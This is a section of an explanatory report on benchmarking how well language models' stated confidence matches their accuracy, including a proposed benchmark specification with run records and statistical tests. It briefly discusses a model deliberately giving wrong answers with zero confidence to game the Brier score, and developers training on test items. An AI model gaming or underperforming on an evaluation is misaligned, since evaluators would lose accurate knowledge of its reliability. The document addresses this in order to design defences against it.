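Two of UQLM's options need care when comparing models. One replaces the original reply with an answer from the most probable group of equivalent replies, so turning it on can change accuracy as well as confidence. The other fits the ensemble's weights to a set of graded answers, and unless the user supplies a grading function, the model grades its own answers against the reference. Lenient grading would then affect how the package calculates that model's confidence.

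### Stored replies and recalculated scores

When two methods are tested on separately generated replies, their results can differ because of random variation in the replies as well as differences between the methods. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, avoided this by generating replies to science and mathematics questions once, storing them, and applying four methods to the same text. Their software saves the output of each step in an evaluation, so after a change it reruns only the steps that the change affects.

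The study used 250 questions from each dataset and ten replies per prompt. For multiple-choice questions, the model judged each of the four options separately, which made 10,000 replies per dataset. The total across 12 models was 685,000 replies. Generating that many again for every new method would be very expensive.

Of the four methods, only agreement among the ten replies was well calibrated. Stated confidence clustered at a few high values, as in other studies, and P(True) was often close to 1 whether or not the answer was right. The fourth method multiplies the confidences of all the tokens in a reply, which doesn't work for long replies. Even if each of 1,000 tokens has a confidence of 0.99, the product is about 0.00004.

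These results are good evidence for agreement, but they aren't directly comparable with calibration on ordinary multiple-choice tests. A model that rejected all four options every time would never choose an answer, yet 75% of its judgements would be right. One of the published summaries also correlates each bin's confidence with its accuracy, giving every non-empty bin equal weight. If the bins have confidences of 50%, 70% and 90% and accuracies of 20%, 40% and 60%, the correlation is 1, although the model is overconfident by 30 percentage points in every bin. Müller and colleagues also publish ECE and calibration plots, which would reveal this overconfidence.

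The team's public release contains the confidence scores but not the 685,000 replies. Outsiders can recalculate ECE with different bins, but they would have to generate the replies again to test a new parser or a new method that reads the text. With the software, the team could share the replies too.

Inspect also separates generating replies from scoring them. Users can postpone scoring, score an old log again with a new scorer, and edit individual scores. They can therefore correct marking errors like those in Cacioli's study without running the models again, even if a company has since withdrawn them. But one set of replies can have several sets of scores, so each set of scores needs a record of the scorer and judge that produced it. Stored replies also can't show how a model would have responded to a new prompt.

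### A default that looks like a perfect score

The small open-source tool reliability-eval leaves out items that have no confidence value, according to its *Calibration* documentation. If no item has one, the tool returns an ECE of 0, the same score as perfect calibration, so a broken run could rank first on a leaderboard. In the same situation, it correctly returns an empty Brier score.

If the parser can't read the format of a model's confidences, they are all missing, and the model ranks first with an ECE of 0. The error is harder to notice in an average. If a model has an ECE of 0.20 on each of five datasets and the parser fails completely on one, the average falls to 0.16, which looks like an improvement.

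Returning an empty value would fix the case where all confidences are missing, but not the case where most are. If 990 of 1,000 are missing, the tool calculates ECE from the other ten, and the result is mostly noise. This is another reason to publish the number of missing confidences.

### The Google DeepMind and Kaggle contest

A hosted platform can fix some of these settings for everyone. In March 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, opened a contest for new tests of AI systems. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced its five tracks in *Measuring progress toward AGI*: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The prizes totalled $200,000: two of $10,000 in each track and four grand prizes of $25,000 each. Entries closed on 16 April, with results due on 1 June.

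Kaggle supplied the Community Benchmarks platform and a set of leading models to test. Entrants designed the rest, including the questions or games, the prompts and the scoring. The contest accompanied a proposal to test AI systems on private questions and compare their results with those of a representative sample of adults.

zxsimon, in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, describes entering two tracks with a partner. For metacognition, zxsimon favoured betting games over stated confidence, because a stated number may have no effect on what a model does next. A bet can reveal a range for the model's confidence. If a model accepts a bet that wins 1 point or loses 3, but refuses one that wins 1 or loses 9, its confidence should be between 75% and 90%. This assumes that the model tries to maximise its expected score and is indifferent to risk, as zxsimon acknowledges.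 zxsimon also argues that bets make models easier to compare than stated confidence does. That is doubtful, because two equally confident models may differ in how cautiously they bet.

Turn Bench, the pair's winning entry in executive functions, consists of simple strategy games, such as one where the player gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm, and the goal changes partway through. The platform apparently couldn't reuse the earlier part of a conversation, so the model had to process the whole game again every turn. To reduce the cost, zxsimon shortened the prompts and made the software end games early. In the farm game, a model wins as soon as it switches to the right strategy, without having to finish the game. The human comparison group was five people, far from a representative sample.

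Neither account names the winners of the metacognition track. The winning entries' scores are comparable only if they used the same items, prompts and scoring, which the contest didn't require. Two scoring rules can correctly give different scores to the same behaviour. For example, if a model is 70% confident in every answer and is right 70% of the time, an entry that scores 100 × (1 − ECE) would give it 100, while an entry that has it bet one point on each answer would give it 70 − 30 = 40 out of 100.

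Readers can still compare models within one entry if they all ran with the same settings. Comparing ranks across entries is less safe, because one entry may test calibration and another discrimination, and these two measures ranked the two models in the ten-question example in opposite orders.

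## A worked specification for a common benchmark

The results so far are specific enough to settle most of the design choices in a shared calibration benchmark. The specification below is a proposal that no organisation has adopted. It covers the confidence a model states in short factual answers, given without search or other tools. It doesn't test whether the model acts on that confidence, which needs a separate task with the scoring rule stated in the prompt.

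| Choice | Proposed setting | Result behind the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Private items | 2,000 questions, chosen without testing them on models | Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that certain models got wrong, which made those models look overconfident |
| Public items | 500 questions from the same pool | Readers found many wrong references in Humanity's Last Exam, but nobody outside can check ConfidenceBench |
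| Known-probability items | 300 simulated cases, with a separate score | ProbabilityBench can measure errors on single items, but a short program can do well on it without self-monitoring |
| Main prompt | Answer and probability in one reply, from 0 to 100 | Dai and Wang's label "no confidence at all" could mean 0% or a random guess |
| First variant | Confidence in a second turn | The second turn nearly doubled ChatGPT's calibration error on TriviaQA |
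| Second variant | Scale from 0 to 20 | Dai and Wang's gain from this scale needs an independent test |
| Missing replies | Squared error of 0.25, with the number published | Different rules would move GPT-5 Nano's Brier score from 0.108 to 0.295 |
| Main score | Brier score on the private items | ECE ignores discrimination, and AUROC ignores calibration |
| Companion scores | Accuracy, improvement over a constant confidence, AUROC, and ECE with its chance range | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost equal Brier scores for different reasons |
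| Second source of confidence | Agreement among ten more samples, on 500 private items | Many closed models return no token probabilities |
| Control | Gain from a model's own confidence over that of other models | The average judgement of 20 models predicted GPT-4o's correctness slightly better than its own confidence did |

The models in the control should be open-weight, so that anyone can run them again later. A full test takes about 9,300 calls per model, including 5,000 for the repeated samples. A team with less money could skip those and still get the main score.

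### The questions

The maintainers randomly split one pool of questions into public and private sets. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a test of whether models lie under pressure, similarly uses one collection process for both sets. A model that does much better on the public questions has probably trained on them. With 500 public and 2,000 private questions, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 4.5 points for a model with 70% accuracy, so only a larger gap is evidence of such training.

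Every question needs an answer that won't change, or a date in its wording that fixes the answer. Writers should also avoid requests for passages from copyrighted books, which caused most of the refusals on ConfidenceBench. Two people other than the writer answer each question before it enters the pool. If 2% of the reference answers are still wrong, a perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy will look only 1.8 points overconfident.

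### One prompt and two variants

The main prompt reads:

> Give a short answer to the question, with no explanation. If you are unsure, give your best guess. On the next line, write the probability that your answer is correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100, where 100 means certainly correct, 50 means as likely to be correct as incorrect, and 0 means certainly incorrect.

Asking for a best guess gives the harness an answer to score on every question. The reply is plain text because GPT-5.1 returned no token probabilities when a request enforced a JSON format.

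The two variants run on the same 500 private items. If two models change places under either variant, they share a rank.

The first variant, the two-turn version, also guards against the Brier score's incentive to give a bad answer with 0% confidence. The model answers before it is asked for a confidence, so it has no obvious reason to choose a bad answer. If its accuracy is clearly higher there than with the main prompt, the maintainers should look for deliberate wrong answers. When the two prompts lead to different correctness on 10% of the 500 items, an accuracy difference of more than about 3 points is unlikely to be chance. A developer could train a model to give bad answers in both versions, but the model would then probably answer ordinary users' questions badly too.

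### Missing replies

The harness repeats a call up to three times if it fails for technical reasons. If a reply has an answer but no readable confidence between 0 and 100, the harness uses 50%. If it has no answer, the harness counts it as wrong, also with 50% confidence, so the squared error is 0.25 in both cases.

Scoring a refusal as a squared error of 0.25 removes the incentive to refuse. A model that states its true probability p of being correct has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25, so it can't improve its expected score by refusing. An overconfident model could improve its expected score by refusing, but it would gain just as much by answering and stating 50%.

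The rule for scoring missing replies matters even when few are missing. If 2% are missing, giving them the maximum error of 1 instead of the 0.25 that comes from a confidence of 50% would raise the Brier score by 0.015, about the gap between two close models. A model with more than 2% missing should get no rank. AUROC and ECE should leave out missing replies, because the model didn't state the 50% confidence assigned to them.

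### A sample run record

The values in this record are invented:

```
run_id:             2026-11-03-0137
purpose:            final run
benchmark_version:  1.0
model_requested:    example-model-2026-08-14
model_returned:     example-model-2026-08-14
provider:           developer's own API
reasoning_effort:   high
temperature:        1.0 (provider default)
tools:              none
system_prompt:      none
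prompt:             main, hash 4b1e09c7
data_version:       private-2026, 2,000 items, hash d03a71f5
parser:             1.2, code revision 7c41e0d
judge:              example-judge-2026-06-30, prompt 1.1
raw_replies:        replies-0137.jsonl
judge_replies:      judge-0137.jsonl
```

The file of raw replies has one entry for each item:

```
item:           G-0412
raw_reply:      Answer: Sydney / Confidence: 80
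answer:         Sydney
confidence:     0.80
status:         complete
label:          0
squared_error:  0.64
```

The prompt hash is a fingerprint of the prompt's text, so two runs with the same hash used the same prompt. The harness should calculate it from the final text it sends, including any system prompt and chat formatting, since both can affect the result.

The data hash should cover the list of items in the run as well as their wording. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) repeated 14 HELM tests on three models and compared the new scores with the official ones item by item. On one test, the researchers couldn't compare any items because the rows had changed order and the same recipe selected different ones. On another, the official record contained empty replies from one family of models, each scored zero, while the new run produced real replies. The researchers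 found both problems only because they had the individual replies.

### Shared formats and official guidance

*Every Eval Ever* is a shared format and public database for evaluation results of all kinds. Each record states who produced the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, the scores, and optionally the individual replies. The sample record would fit this format, and details such as the parser version could go in the field for additional information.

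Batzner and colleagues also found that, averaged over the 31 reporting formats in their database, only 23% of results include the temperature and only 27% include the platform that ran the model. They cite LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on MMLU with one harness and 48.8 with another.

Their format accepts incomplete records, which is sensible for a database that collects old results. But a benchmark that ranks models should reject a run with an empty field and store the formula for each score. The format records whether a lower score is better, but that doesn't tell a reader whether an ECE uses squared gaps. The researchers found the same problem with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For Llama-2-7B, the same total loss gives 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, and papers call both numbers "perplexity".

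Official guidance covers much of the run record too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft on automated benchmarks in January 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to keep complete logs of both the tested model and the judge, and to record the model version, provider, code revision and settings. Its guidance is for capability tests in general and includes no procedure for obtaining a model's confidence.

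The proposal differs from this guidance on version numbers. The International Network suggests three-part numbers such as 1.0.0, in which the last part changes after a bug fix. But a bug fix can change results a lot, as Cacioli's corrected grader did. The Inspect Evals rule is safer because it raises the main number whenever old and new scores may no longer be comparable.

The network also advises evaluators to check an automatic judge against human judgements on a representative sample. A calibration benchmark needs such a sample for each model, because a single error rate for all models would hide differences between them. Cacioli's first grader, for example, failed to recognise far more of one model's correct answers than of another's.

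### Comparing two models on the same items

Because both models answer the same questions, the comparison should use the difference on each question. For item i, let

dᵢ = (pᵢᴬ − yᵢᴬ)² − (pᵢᴮ − yᵢᴮ)²

where p is the stated confidence and y the correctness label. If the N differences have mean d̄ and standard deviation s, then

standard error = s / √N
z = d̄ / (s / √N)

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

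Suppose the mean difference between two models is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.25. With 200 items, the standard error is 0.25/√200 = 0.0177 and z is about 1.1. With 1,000 items, the standard error is 0.0079 and z is about 2.5. The difference could easily be due to chance on a test the size of ConfidenceBench, but probably not on one five times larger.

An observed difference of 0.02 is statistically significant with about 600 items, but a benchmark of that size would miss a true difference of 0.02 half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time requires (2.8 × 0.25 / 0.02)² = 1,225 items, and detecting a true difference of 0.01 at the same rate requires 4,900. With its 2,000 private items, the proposed benchmark would detect a true difference of about 0.016 at that rate.

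Comparing the models question by question makes the test more sensitive because both tend to do badly on the same questions. If each model's squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the two sets are correlated at 0.5, the differences also have a standard deviation of 0.25. Treating the two sets as independent would give 0.35, and z for 1,000 items would fall from 2.5 to 1.8.

These formulas assume that the questions are independent of each other. If five questions come from the same article, a model that knows the article may do well on all five. With equal groups of m questions whose differences have a correlation of r within each group, the variance of the mean grows by a factor of

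1 + (m − 1)r

For groups of five questions and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2. The 1,000 questions provide as much information as about 455 independent ones, and z falls from 2.5 to 1.7. The harness should store a group label for each question and calculate the standard error from groups instead of single questions.

Repeating runs helps less than adding questions. Suppose the differences have a variance of 0.0625, of which 0.04 comes from the questions and 0.0225 from random variation between runs. The table shows z for the same mean difference of 0.02.

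| Design | Replies per model | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, one run | 1,000 | 0.0079 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 questions, three runs | 3,000 | 0.0069 | 2.9 |
| 3,000 questions, one run | 3,000 | 0.0046 | 4.4 |

The second design requires averaging each question's three results before calculating the standard error. Treating the 3,000 replies as independent would give a z of 4.4 instead of 2.9.

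A more general method estimates all these sources of variation together. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use generalised linear mixed models, a type of regression that can separate these sources and estimate the difficulty of each item. According to NIST, which published their report, this often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The report illustrates the method with 22 models on three benchmarks. Those benchmarks mark answers as right or wrong, so a harness would have to adapt the method to squared errors. The simpler paired test is enough for most comparisons of two models.

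### Ranking many models

Twenty models make 190 pairs. If all twenty were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about nine or ten significant differences on average.

Scale Labs ranks models by their 95% confidence intervals. A model's rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval is better than its own, so models can share a rank. This method avoids most false differences but doesn't use the fact that the models answered the same questions. With 1,000 items and the standard deviations above, two models' scores must differ by 0.031 for their intervals to separate, but by only 0.0155 for the paired test to find a difference.

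A better rule would keep the shared ranks but count the models that are significantly better in a paired test with Holm's correction. This correction compares the smallest of the 190 p-values with 0.05/190, the next with 0.05/189 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The smallest p-value passes if z is above about 3.65, which means a gap of 0.029 with 1,000 items or 0.020 with 2,000. For the first pair, the correction is therefore almost as strict as separate intervals, but it becomes less strict as more pairs pass.

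The maintainers should publish the ranking rule, the main score and how they will treat missing replies before they see any results. In calibration, the choice of score can reverse a ranking, as it did for the two models in the ten-question example. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning evaluations, includes a step for registering such plans in a time-stamped repository.

### Comparing one release with the next

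Stored replies are enough to update old results after some changes but not others.

| Change in the new release | What makes old results comparable |
|---|---|
| Corrected reference or removed item | Rescore the stored replies of every model |
| New parser or judge | Rescore the stored replies of every model |
| New items | Compare models on the items in both releases, and make bridge runs |
| New prompt or confidence scale | Make bridge runs on all items |

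A bridge run evaluates the same models on the old and new versions of a benchmark. Suppose five models' Brier scores rise by 0.010, 0.011, 0.012, 0.013 and 0.014. The average rise is 0.012, and it would be reasonable to add that to the old score of a model that was run only on the old version. If the changes are −0.005, 0.005, 0.010, 0.020 and 0.030, the average is again 0.012, but the adjusted score could be wrong by more than the gap between close competitors. In that case, only models with results on both versions are safe to compare. The second pattern is more realistic for large revisions, since one model's AA-Omniscience score rose with version 1.1 while most others fell.

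Some of the bridge models should be open-weight, because a company can withdraw a closed model before the next release.

If the maintainers removed only the items that models now get right, those models would look overconfident, just as screening the questions made models look overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam.

The proposal avoids this by retiring 500 randomly chosen private items each year. The other 1,500 should be about as hard as before, and old and new models can be compared directly on them if the prompt stays the same. The maintainers then publish the retired items with all the stored replies, so outsiders can check the references and recalculate old scores, which they can't do for ConfidenceBench.

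### Models that change behind an unchanged name

Two runs of the "same" model may differ even when the questions and software are identical. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* analyses the answers to 22 of these questions and finds that the chatbots were often accurate but sometimes presented outdated information as current. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the findings, describes a question about when England last won a major football trophy. Several chatbots gave the correct answer, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others.

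These changes don't prove that the companies altered their models. An unchanged model with a 60% chance of answering correctly each day would be right on about 42 of 70 days and switch between right and wrong about 33 times. Different search results could have the same effect in a chatbot that searches the web. The findings do show that one run on one day can be misleading about how a chatbot answers a particular question.

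The International Network warns that changes in a provider's configuration can also cause real changes in a model's behaviour, and that providers may run the same model with different context lengths or at lower numerical precision. It also notes that replies vary even at temperature 0, partly because of how providers batch requests. A dated model identifier therefore helps but doesn't guarantee identical behaviour.

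A harness can check for drift by repeating 200 private questions each month with the same settings. Two runs on the same day show how much the replies vary by chance, and a later run shows whether they have changed by more than that. Average confidence is a sensitive measure. If the change in confidence per question has a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, 200 questions will usually reveal a shift of about 2 points in the average. The Brier score is noisier. If the change in score per question has a standard deviation of 0.15, the same test would reliably detect only a shift of about 0.03 or more in the average.

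If the monthly check finds a change, the harness should list the later results as a new model. A model without a dated identifier should appear in the table with the date of its run.

### The case against one standard prompt

A single prompt may favour some models. One added phrase cut o3's calibration error on GSM8K from 24 to 9, so o3's rank could depend on which version of the prompt a benchmark used. The International Network advises evaluators always to score replies in the same way, but to standardise prompts and settings only as far as the evaluation's purpose requires, since a model's results on a prompt that works badly for it are a poor measure of its abilities.

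A calibration benchmark can follow this advice with two columns. The first uses the standard prompt and determines the ranking. The second uses prompts that developers choose themselves and improve using only the public questions. Its results must be reported on the private questions, because picking the prompt with the best public score makes that score misleading. If a developer tries 20 equally good prompts on the public questions, and each Brier score has an independent chance error of about 0.011, the best of the 20 will look about 0.02 better than it is.

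The standard prompt should still determine the ranking. If every developer chose its own prompt, the scores would partly measure how much effort each had put into prompts, and most users never see those prompts. The two variants reduce the advantage a model gets if the standard prompt happens to suit it, because models that change places under a variant share a rank. The variants can't rule out a bias common to all three prompts.

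The second objection is that developers will train on a popular test. Max Fenkell, Scale AI's head of policy, argues in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models overfit to widely distributed tests. His company sells private tests, but the concern is reasonable. Keeping questions private helps only partly, because a closed model's developer receives them through its API. NIST's new testing programme offers a possible solution. Developers can submit models for testing on hidden data, which NIST promises to keep out of training, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The programme starts with models that handle images as well as text, but a similar arrangement could work for calibration.

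Training on the prompt differs from training on the questions because it can teach a model to state accurate probabilities in general. If that skill carries over to new questions and wordings, the benchmark has done some good. If it works only with the standard prompt, the training does harm. This is a risk because Steyvers and colleagues found that training on one kind of confidence report didn't reliably improve another. The maintainers could test for it by adding a new wording to each release and publishing that wording only after the runs.

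A third worry is that a standard can spread a mistake. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's version of Humanity's Last Exam treats a missing confidence as 100%, as the original does. Complete run records are the best protection, since anyone with the raw replies can apply a different rule. Records are useful whatever prompt a team chooses, so the case for standardizing them is stronger than the case for standardizing the prompt. Teams that can't agree on a prompt could still adopt the standard record first.
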